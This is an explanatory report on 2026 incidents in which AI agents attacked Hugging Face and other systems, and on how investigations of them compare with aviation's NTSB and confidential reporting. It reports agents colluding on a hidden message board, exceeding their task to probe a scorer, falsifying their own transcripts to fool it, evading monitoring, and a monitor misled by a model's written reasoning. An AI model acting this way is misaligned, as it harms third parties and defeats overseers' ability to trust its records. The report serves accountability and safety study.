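The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on AI the week after OpenAI's first statement. According to the committee, Senator Maria Cantwell used the attack to argue for a strong federal system for testing models. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The states also told the company to preserve its records and stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could show it could run them safely.

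On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws. Unlike the letters from Congress, a subpoena is a legal order to produce documents. This one covered the company's safety protocols, its records of how the models behaved and an account of the damage. OpenAI replied that it would share its technical report with the authorities and publish its findings, which it did two days later.

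Officials who learn about an incident from the company involved start with the company's description of it. The Alabama Attorney General's subpoena, for example, defines the "July 2026 Intrusion" partly as the events described in OpenAI's blog post and anything related to them. The state had little other information, since the wiki story came out 11 days after the subpoena.

Representative Casar asked OpenAI for the agents' logs. In its reply of 31 August, OpenAI pointed to its published material instead, which the Office of Representative Casar called "insufficient". After the wiki story, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI about an effort by its agents to evade monitoring that was wider "than previously disclosed". The letter, as published by Capitol Releases, quotes an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a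 while".

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the next day. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that the company had redacted many important details from its report.

### How voluntary the disclosures were

| Incident | Began | First to notice | When the organisation responsible found out | Who heard before the public | Its public statement |
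|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | 11 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | Hugging Face | 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three | April (earliest) | Anthropic | 23–24 July | Irregular and two of the three victims | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | Anthropic | August | Affected parties | 9 September |
| AISI's tests | 25 July | AISI | 28 July | GitHub and other affected parties | 4 August |
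| German wiki | 24 May | The wiki's moderator | By 22 June, as outside researchers infer | Unclear | 5 September |

These organisations disclosed a great deal once they decided to speak. OpenAI's technical report is 38 pages long, gives the time of many events to the minute, and documents missed warnings that outsiders would have struggled to discover. OpenAI told Hugging Face what had happened on the day it made the connection, whereas Cruise took a month to put the dragging in a written report. The Pentagon had not published its Minab inquiry by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike.

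OpenAI had seen warning signs for just over seven weeks before Hugging Face's announcement, but seems to have told nobody outside the company except the maker of the faulty software. Its responders had found the stolen credentials, so it would probably have asked Hugging Face privately to cancel them even without the announcement. But nothing OpenAI did before 16 July suggests that it was preparing a public admission.

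The wiki episode is the closest thing to a test of what OpenAI does when no victim speaks publicly. OpenAI stayed silent for more than ten weeks after most of the activity stopped. In June it could reasonably have seen the episode as a nuisance on a site that hardly anyone used. By late July it knew that agents sharing messages in places they were not supposed to use had gone on to attack another company, but it still left the wiki out of a long report about that attack.

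Anthropic is a better example of voluntary disclosure. Its victims had noticed nothing, so it could have told them privately without publishing anything. But it only looked for incidents because OpenAI had published, and OpenAI published after Hugging Face did. AISI found its own incident within days and disclosed it a week later without pressure from a victim. AISI is also a public body with no model to sell, and two companies had already made similar admissions, which must have made its own less embarrassing.

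The events of this one summer suggest that outsiders had more influence over whether OpenAI spoke than over how much it then said, though a single case can't show what AI companies would normally do. The delay may have affected other companies. If OpenAI had published in early June what its staff saw in late May, Anthropic might have started its search about seven weeks sooner.

Earlier publication would not have guaranteed that everyone acted on it. Anthropic stopped its tests two days after OpenAI's statement, but AISI's agents began their unsanctioned activity four days after it, in a test that AISI had deliberately connected to the internet.

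## Investigation without blame in aviation

OpenAI and Anthropic largely chose how to investigate their agents' break-ins, whereas after a plane crash a government body leads the inquiry, not the airline or aircraft manufacturer.

The no-blame rule for air accident investigations comes from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. It makes prevention the "sole objective" of an investigation and keeps proceedings over blame or liability separate. The country where the aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed or built, and the operator's home country, can each send a representative, who may bring advisers from the manufacturer or the airline.

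### How the NTSB investigates a crash

Congress requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States. The NTSB adopted 1,436 reports in 2025 across all forms of transport, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control.

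A collision near Washington on 29 January 2025 shows how the process works. At 8:48 p.m. an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided as the jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on board died. Pilots were flying both aircraft, and the automation that mattered most was a system on the jet that warns pilots about nearby traffic.

The NTSB learned of the crash within about 12 minutes and sent a team the next day, according to its report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Securing the flight recorders is an early priority, and here they showed that the helicopter crew missed part of an instruction. About 20 seconds before impact, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet. The words "pass behind that" are missing from the helicopter's voice recording because one of its pilots had pressed the talk switch for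 0.8 seconds and blocked them. With only the tower's recording, investigators might have concluded that the crew ignored the instruction.

The NTSB had 50 to 60 staff on this case, and it also relies on *parties*, organisations that lend it technical experts. It named 13, including the FAA, the Army, the airline, the helicopter's manufacturer, and the pilots' and controllers' unions. Parties help gather facts and can propose findings, but the NTSB does its own analysis. It doesn't let them send lawyers or anyone who represents claimants or insurers.

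A party that breaks the rules can lose its access. In June 2024 a Boeing executive gave reporters unpublished details about a panel that had blown out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and described the investigation as a search for the worker responsible. The NTSB replied that it was looking for the probable cause, not someone to blame, and stopped sharing investigative information with Boeing.

Investigators usually publish a preliminary report about a month after a crash, which gives facts but does not determine the cause. The report on the Washington crash came out on 11 March 2025. FLYING's *NTSB Urges 'Immediate Action' at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair* reports that the NTSB already saw an "intolerable risk" at the airport. That day, the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations, asking the FAA to close part of the helicopter route when jets were using the runway it crossed, and to find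 an alternative route. The FAA had restricted helicopters immediately after the crash, and it removed that part of the route from its charts three days after the recommendations.

That summer the NTSB questioned witnesses in public for three days. It also put its evidence in a *public docket*, which anyone can read and which grew to more than 19,000 pages (NTSB, 2026). Outsiders can check the NTSB's conclusions against the docket. Representative Casar might have checked OpenAI's conclusions in the same way if the company had given him its agents' logs.

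Finally, the Board's members, whom the president appoints, vote in public on the probable cause. On 27 January 2026 they adopted 74 findings and 50 recommendations, two more recommendations than staff had proposed, KTVZ reports. The Board listed the FAA first among the causes, for placing a helicopter route too close to a runway approach, failing to review the route, and relying too much on pilots to see and avoid each other. It also named the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the overloaded control tower, and the Army's failure to teach its pilots about altimeter errors.

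### Recommendations that the FAA can refuse

The most contested of the 50 recommendations concerns ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions. Most aircraft near busy airports already have to broadcast (ADS-B Out). The NTSB wants them to receive other aircraft's broadcasts too (ADS-B In) and to warn their pilots aloud. In a simulation of the Washington collision, ADS-B In first warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact. The jet's actual system warned them about 20 seconds before impact and did not announce where to look.

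The NTSB has argued for ADS-B In since 2008. In November 2024, twelve weeks before the collision, the FAA refused to require it even for air tours in busy areas because it considered its existing rules adequate. The FAA must answer each recommendation but does not have to accept it. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the NTSB had judged 11 of the FAA's 33 answers unacceptable by September 2026. The NTSB can give an answer this rating because the FAA disagreed, offered an inadequate alternative or was too slow.

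A regulator should arguably be able to refuse the NTSB's recommendations, because the NTSB doesn't have to pay for them or weigh them against other uses of the money. J. Todd Inman, a Board member who supports ADS-B In, warned that many older jets lack the necessary equipment and that attackers can jam or fake the signals. FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame* reports that Jennifer Homendy, the Board's chair, told senators that American Airlines had fitted ADS-B In for about $50,000 a plane. Inman's concerns are good reasons to phase in a requirement, but weaker reasons to still have none 17 years after the NTSB first asked for one.

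Homendy also said the collision would not have happened if a Senate bill requiring ADS-B had been law, according to Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash*. A simulation cannot establish this, since the pilots would still have had to find the helicopter in the dark and avoid it. The bill passed the Senate but fell one vote short in the House. Blair (2026) reports in *Congressional leaders reach bipartisan aviation safety deal following deadly 2025 crash* that congressional leaders agreed on 7 December 2026 to require ADS-B In by 2031.

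### What a jury may see

US law bars anyone from using any part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages. Without this rule, each party would have a financial reason to fight over every sentence, and the investigation would start to resemble a trial.

The bar covers only the Board's own report, including its findings and probable cause. Lawyers can use the factual reports that individual investigators write, subject to the ordinary rules of evidence. Investigators can also testify about what they observed, but they cannot give an opinion on the cause. Cockpit voice recordings have stricter protection, though a judge can let the two sides hear one if a fair trial requires it.

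Suppose a widow sues an airline, and the Board has concluded that poor maintenance caused the crash. Her lawyer can't read that conclusion to the jury, but he can show them the maintenance records, the flight data and photographs of the broken part, then call an engineer who has studied this evidence and independently reached the same conclusion. She has to pay for the engineer, but she has lost very little evidence.

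### Warnings in the FAA's own data

The Washington investigation found that the FAA had had evidence of the danger for years. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. Many of these encounters were probably harmless, because pilots who can see each other may fly that close. But in 85 of them, about two a month, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

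One common measure made Reagan National look safer than average, but it did not cover descending airliners at the height where the jet and the helicopter collided. The measure counts how often an alarm tells airline pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. The alarm went off 13.9 times per 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with 21.7 nationally. To limit false alarms, its designers had made it stay silent below 900 feet during descent, and the collision happened at 278 feet.

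The FAA's software flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and its reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision. Controllers had noticed the danger much earlier. After a near miss in about the same place in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or removing the helicopter route. Managers did not adopt the proposal, and members of the group recalled getting little explanation. The FAA also refused to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, because it used the term "hotspots" only for places on the ground.

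Other organisations had only part of the evidence. The Army did not collect safety data from its helicopters, and the airline could not see the FAA's radar-based figures. Helicopter operators often did not know they had set off an airliner's alarm, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

Hindsight makes the pattern look more obvious than it was, and neither the airline nor the pilots' union had spotted it. But the controllers had, and their proposal would have removed the route before the crash instead of six weeks after it.

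### Two 737 MAX crashes in 132 days

In the 737 MAX crashes, automation was directly at fault. Boeing had given the aircraft a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down without a pilot's approval when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Pilots could counteract it or switch off the motor it used, so it was a form of supervised automation, but Boeing had left it out of their manual.

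Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. A badly calibrated sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS. The same thing had happened on the aircraft's previous flight, when a third pilot was in the cockpit and the crew switched off the stabiliser motor and landed. Their written report left out the most important symptoms, and the airline put the aircraft back into service the next morning.

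Boeing warned pilots about the sensor problem on 6 November, and the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to their manuals the next day. In December an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, before Boeing had finished, MCAS forced down Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, killing 157 people. Indonesia published its final report that October, within the 12 months that Annex 13 recommends but more than seven months after the second crash.

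A faster final report might not have saved the Ethiopian flight, because Boeing and the FAA knew within about a week of the first crash that one bad sensor could set off MCAS. They expected pilots to cope once the pilots had instructions. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the motor, but they could not adjust the aircraft's trim by hand. When they switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. To prevent the second crash, the FAA would have had to ground the fleet on incomplete evidence, as it did three days after that crash.

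The Boeing 737 MAX stayed grounded in the United States until November 2020. Boeing's redesign of MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, counts as learning in the strict sense. The new version compares two sensors, and pilots can always overpower it.

### The argument for separating causes from blame

The argument for no-blame investigation has five premises:

1. Investigators need information that the people and companies involved hold.
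2. Those people and companies will hold some of it back if they fear that someone will use it against them.
3. They have less to fear from an inquiry that can't punish anyone and whose conclusions stay out of court.
4. An inquiry that looks for a culprit tends to stop at the last person who made a mistake, and the conditions that led to the mistake remain.
5. Other institutions can still decide on blame and compensation, using their own evidence.

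Investigators still need to hear from the people involved, although recorders and radar have made them less dependent on witnesses. The recording of the blocked instruction would have been just as useful if every witness had stayed silent, but no recorder could show why FAA managers rejected the controllers' proposals.

Fear also keeps people quiet. One FAA safety specialist would not speak to the NTSB's investigators until she had retired. She had described harassment for objecting to unsafe practices, so the threat came from inside the FAA, and keeping the Board's report out of court could not protect her from that. Homendy said that retaliation occurred even after she had made the organisations at the hearing promise not to retaliate. (Confidential reporting by pilots and controllers addresses this fear more directly.)

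The claim that the legal bar makes witnesses more open is the weakest part of the argument, at least in the United States. The facts a witness gives investigators can still reach a jury through the docket, because the bar mainly keeps out the Board's opinion of what the witness did.

Even if every witness is completely frank, finding a culprit can leave the conditions behind an accident in place. After the DCA midair collision, investigators could easily have blamed the helicopter crew and stopped there, since the crew were flying above the route's maximum altitude and had said they could see the jet. But in one 13-month period, 49% of helicopter flights on that stretch exceeded the limit at some point. Investigators could also have blamed the controller. Homendy (2026) told senators in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that he was responsible for 12 aircraft about 90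 seconds before the collision, although his supervisor had enough staff to give the helicopters to someone else. Replacing the crew and the controller would not have changed the route or the workload.

Homendy goes further and argues that human error in a complex system "isn't a cause; it's a consequence." That seems too strong. An error can be both, and an inquiry can call it a cause without recommending punishment. The Board itself listed the crew's failure to keep clear of the jet among the causes.

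The last premise depends on prosecutors and courts doing their jobs. After the MAX crashes, prosecutors and a House committee gave the fullest account of what Boeing had told the FAA. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. A jury acquitted the only person to stand trial, a former Boeing pilot. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the charge against the company at the Justice Department's request, although many of the victims' families objected.

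### Whether the party system favours manufacturers

A manufacturer often knows the most about an aircraft and has the most to lose from the findings. The NTSB's party system lets the manufacturer's engineers join the investigation but excludes the victims' representatives. The manufacturer can therefore learn facts months before the families' lawyers do, which helps it prepare for a lawsuit. In a 1999 study for the NTSB, RAND warned about this conflict of interest and recommended using more outside experts.

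An earlier Boeing case suggests that access to an investigation does not guarantee a manufacturer the result it wants. After a 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132 people, Boeing argued that a pilot had probably pressed the wrong rudder pedal. The Board concluded in 1999 that a jammed valve had most likely moved the rudder the opposite way from the pilot's command. In the Washington case, the findings were most critical of the FAA, even though it was a party to the investigation.

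It helps that parties often have opposing interests. A controllers' union will challenge an account that unfairly blames the controller, and an airline will do the same for its pilots. Families have no such representative. The NTSB could let them nominate an independent engineer, bound by the same confidentiality rules as everyone else, which would reduce the imbalance without bringing in their lawyers.

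Governments can have a stake in the outcome too. Ethiopia's government owns the airline that operated Flight 302. Ethiopia's final report on the crash, published in December 2022, concentrated on MCAS and gave little attention to the crew's performance. The NTSB, representing the country that built the aircraft, objected that the report had missed lessons about how crews respond to several alarms at once. French investigators, who had less obvious reason to defend Boeing, also thought it neglected the crew's performance. Annex 13 entitles participating countries to have their comments attached to the final report, but Ethiopia did not attach the NTSB's final comments, so the NTSB published them itself.

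### What victims are owed

Many families want above all to prevent another accident, and relatives of the Washington victims have repeatedly lobbied Congress for new safety rules. But families may also want someone to admit a wrong, and a no-blame report cannot provide that admission.

In the Washington case, the US government accepted liability in a lawsuit in December 2025, a month before the NTSB's vote. It admitted that the helicopter crew had failed to see and avoid the jet, and that a controller had not followed a required procedure. One breach of duty can be enough to establish liability, so the government did not have to explain why the FAA had put a helicopter route there. The families got their acknowledgement from the lawsuit and most of the explanation from the NTSB.

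In November 2021, Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in an agreement with most of the families suing it. In return, the families gave up their claim to punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. The agreement secured compensation but made it less likely that Boeing's executives would have to explain their decisions to a jury.

An inquiry that doesn't assign blame is fair to victims only if they have another way to hold someone responsible. The families in Washington could sue the government, and the Ethiopian families could sue Boeing. The families of the children killed in Minab have no realistic prospect of suing the US military, so a no-blame inquiry into that strike would probably leave them with no way to do so.

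## Independence and access in investigations of AI companies

The NTSB must investigate plane crashes, but no American agency has to investigate when an AI agent breaks into another company's computers. Outside investigators therefore normally need an invitation from the company they are investigating.

An inquiry can be independent in one respect and not in another. Six questions help to separate them:

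1. Who decided to hold the inquiry?
2. Who chose its questions and the dates it covers?
3. Who paid?
4. Who holds the evidence and selects what the investigators see?
5. Who can remove material from the published report?
6. Can the company shut the same investigators out next time?

Investigators who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient with the company, even if it never asks them to be.

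### What METR proposed

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. METR wanted AI companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least review, the investigation of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In May, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

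METR thought an inquiry should first establish what the agents did. That includes which models took part, what safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning changed, whether they deceived people or colluded with each other, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The inquiry should then explain why they did it, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the company's planned fixes would remove the cause.

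Investigators would need enough access to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier examples. The most thorough inquiries would include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. METR acknowledged that all this could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner.

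### Six days at OpenAI

The next day, METR and Redwood Research agreed to a much smaller inquiry at OpenAI. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days on site over three visits. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

OpenAI asked for the inquiry and set its limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period investigated as 7 to 13 July. The investigators say OpenAI's official window opened on 26 June, but nearly all the material they read dated from 7 July or later.

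The investigators had seven questions to answer. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid anything. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have gone further, or how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned corrective steps. The investigators therefore could not examine why on-call staff let a test continue after the alert of 27 June.

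The end date mattered too. OpenAI chose 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then, which makes sense for a study of that attack. But Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that between 13 and 19 July the agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. It quotes the writer Dwarkesh Patel, who observed that the public evidence does not rule out that the agents set up lasting copies of themselves inside OpenAI. Patel doubted that they had, but the public has only OpenAI's account on this question.

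METR and Redwood took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, which they needed to analyse the data. OpenAI also controlled how fast they could spend the credits, and raised the limit tenfold at their request.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the agreement. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish 30, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. According to Wijk and colleagues, apart from these changes and the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

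In an unusually frank footnote, they write that they knew a critical report might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

### Why the second and third visits mattered

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. It first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts that it had selected, then about 200 more.

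On the second visit, they checked how complete this set of transcripts was. They drew 100 random messages from the board the agents had used to communicate and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could trace only three of the 15 to an agent whose transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

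OpenAI then invited them back and provided another 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. This brought the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more to a likely author.

The investigators learned only on this third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The two-day inquiry that OpenAI first planned would have missed this. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits, but it could have stopped after the first one, leaving readers with a report based on less than a third of the evidence.

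### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack, which they recognised was outside their assigned task. Between three and six agents briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

The inquiry also corrected the accepted explanation for the attack. OpenAI had first said that the agents wanted the test's answers, and Platformer had repeated this. But the agents had worked out how to calculate the answers within hours of setting up the board. They mistakenly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, so most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked.

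This belief also explains the falsified records. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL" and then pause. The recorded output is "SPOOFTEST", and there was no pause, because the agent had secretly replaced the command. The investigators found similar falsifications in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small tests, apparently steps towards fooling the scorer rather than people. The investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler tampering.

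### Using a suspect to read the evidence

The three investigators could not have read all this material themselves. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. Even if each transcript had only one million tokens, one person reading full time would need about 30 years to read them all. The investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and checked what they could by hand.

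But GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, while OpenAI's unreleased research model ran the rest. One of the models under investigation was therefore selecting which evidence the investigators should look at.

Some of Sol's errors were ordinary, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart, but others favoured the agents. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy of Sol review the case, it suggested that the first copy might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

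The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they were "not confident we would have detected it if it occurred." Their count of messages depends relatively little on Sol's judgement. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is less certain, because a reader that makes excuses for the agents would tend to miss deception.

Having another developer's model reread a sample of the transcripts would be a useful check. OpenAI might reasonably refuse to send its transcripts to a competitor, but investigators could run an open-weight model on OpenAI's computers.

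### Was it independent?

Critics argued that no other industry would call the investigation independent. OpenAI chose the subject, could cut the text, and could withhold data, computing power or future invitations if it disliked the result. Some thought three people and six days were far too little for an incident of this size.

The investigators argue that bringing outsiders into a live investigation is valuable in itself. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, had its researchers answer questions during a busy period, and supplied more data when they found gaps. They call the exercise "an excellent precedent". As Platformer notes, US law did not require OpenAI to do any of this. The company might have refused an inquiry on stricter terms.

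The inquiry was not a whitewash, because it changed the accepted account of why the agents attacked and revealed that they had tampered with records. Its findings on how the agents behaved deserve more trust than OpenAI's own account would. But OpenAI had control under five of the six tests, with payment as the partial exception, and it excluded the questions most likely to embarrass its managers. The inquiry was therefore closer to an outside study of the agents than to an independent investigation of the incident. As a precedent, it could encourage other companies to open their records, but it could also let them describe six days of access on a narrow topic as an independent investigation.

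### The evidence that explains an agent's conduct

Ezell and colleagues identify three groups of causes. System factors come from how developers built and trained the model. Contextual factors include the agent's instructions, its tools and the environment it works in. Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent understands its situation or reasons about it.

The Hugging Face attack involved all three. Two factors were contextual. The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs were impossible to break into by the permitted method, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat, and a shared software store let the agents find one another. The false belief about the scorer was a cognitive error. The system factor was whatever in the research model's training had made it so persistent, but the agreement with OpenAI put that outside the investigation's scope.

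Investigators need several kinds of evidence to tell these causes apart, and the cases of 2026 exposed a weakness in each.

| Evidence | What it can show | What went wrong in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | What the agent did, and in what order | OpenAI's agents falsified some entries, and the transcripts did not give times for individual actions |
| Recorded reasoning | The reasons the agent gave itself | Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that the real internet was a simulation |
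| Details of tools, systems and training | What the agent could reach, and what its developer had rewarded | OpenAI redacted some details about the main model's training |
| The preserved model | Whether the agent acts differently when the facts change | Nobody could run OpenAI's main model |

The value of a model's recorded reasoning as evidence depends partly on how the model was trained. If a developer penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. Investigators therefore need to know whether the developer did this, especially since recorded reasoning can look like a confession and is the evidence they are most tempted to rely on.

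If a model is preserved, investigators can test its reasoning as well as read it. In one experiment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the preceding conversation. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been at the time. The evidence was therefore clear enough, but Mythos 5 had interpreted it with a bias towards carrying on.

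Questioning the model afterwards was less reliable. Its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see them. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the transcript, the monitor missed the incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. Sol's sympathetic summaries of the OpenAI agents suggest a similar weakness.

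METR and Redwood could not run any of these experiments on the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. It is sensible to lock away a model that has just attacked another company, but OpenAI could still let investigators run it under supervision on computers with no outside connection. Until someone does, investigators will mostly have to infer why the model behaved as it did.

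### Longer access at Anthropic

METR obtained better terms for its investigation of the four Claude incidents. By 9 September it had signed an agreement with Anthropic for an initial eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so METR can look for a wider pattern. It also allows Anthropic's staff to share confidential information. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. METR does not seem to have published its findings by early December.

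Preparing for the inquiry had already uncovered the fourth incident. However, holding the inquiry was Anthropic's choice, and the company can decline to extend it.

A separate arrangement gives METR continuing access to assess risks rather than to investigate a particular incident. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. In its update, Anthropic also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. By that standard, METR's reliance on OpenAI's credits and usage limits in August looks like a weakness.

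A company with no veto over a report can still remove much of the evidence from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers when a finding depended on redacted evidence.

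The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had much weaker formal protection. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted it, but did neither. But those reviewers used only the company's internal risk report. The November team had much deeper access, and so saw far more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

Giving an evaluator better access to a company's secrets can leave the public with conclusions it cannot check. A second evaluator with the same access could check them without publishing the secrets, provided the company did not choose both evaluators.

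## Confidential reporting and protection from punishment

Outside investigators normally arrive after something has gone badly wrong. They seldom hear about a near miss unless somebody involved reports it, and that person may be the one who made the mistake. Aviation reporting programmes get these reports by promising to remove reporters' names and limit their punishment.

### How a report to NASA works

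On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots about the incident, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

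The FAA set up a programme for voluntary reports in 1975, then asked NASA to run it, because pilots were more likely to admit mistakes to an agency that couldn't punish them. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has operated since April 1976. Anyone can use it, though most reports come from pilots. The FAA funds the system, but NASA does not let the system's analysts work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

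In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes reporting that he had briefly entered the edge of the controlled airspace around a busy airport. Another radio call had blocked part of the controller's message, so he thought he had permission to enter when the controller had told him to stay out. No accident followed, but a blocked message also contributed to the 2025 Washington collision.

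A report like his goes through these steps, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

1. The reporter describes the event on a form, which has a strip at the top for a name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they can alert whoever is able to fix it, without naming the reporter.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up details.
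4. NASA sends the strip back as proof of filing, keeps no copy, removes anything else that could identify the people involved, and destroys the original report.

The FAA promises not to ask for these reports or use them to penalise anyone. It can still act on evidence from elsewhere, such as radar, and the pilot then needs the strip to prove they filed a report. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find a violation, but will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate" and the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years. The pilot must also have filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

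Accidents, crimes and events that reveal a lack of competence don't qualify. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name still on them.

The immunity was originally broader, but the FAA came to think it was obstructing enforcement and narrowed it in 1979, despite objections from the aviation community. People kept reporting after the change. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, though some of the growth must come from online forms and from airlines that forward their employees' reports.

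Fewer than 20% of the reports enter the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter of excerpts and has sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could act on them. After a 2023 alert about confusing markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that nobody verifies the reports. They can reveal a hazard but are a poor guide to how often it occurs.

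### Honest error and gross negligence

The FAA's waiver is one version of a just culture, which excuses honest mistakes but not gross negligence or deliberate violations. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) makes this law for aviation by protecting "front-line operators or other persons" from punishment for acts and decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", so a trainee gets more leeway than a captain for the same mistake. Article 16(10) withdraws the protection for wilful misconduct and for "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional care. In the second case, the carelessness must also cause foreseeable damage or seriously compromise safety.

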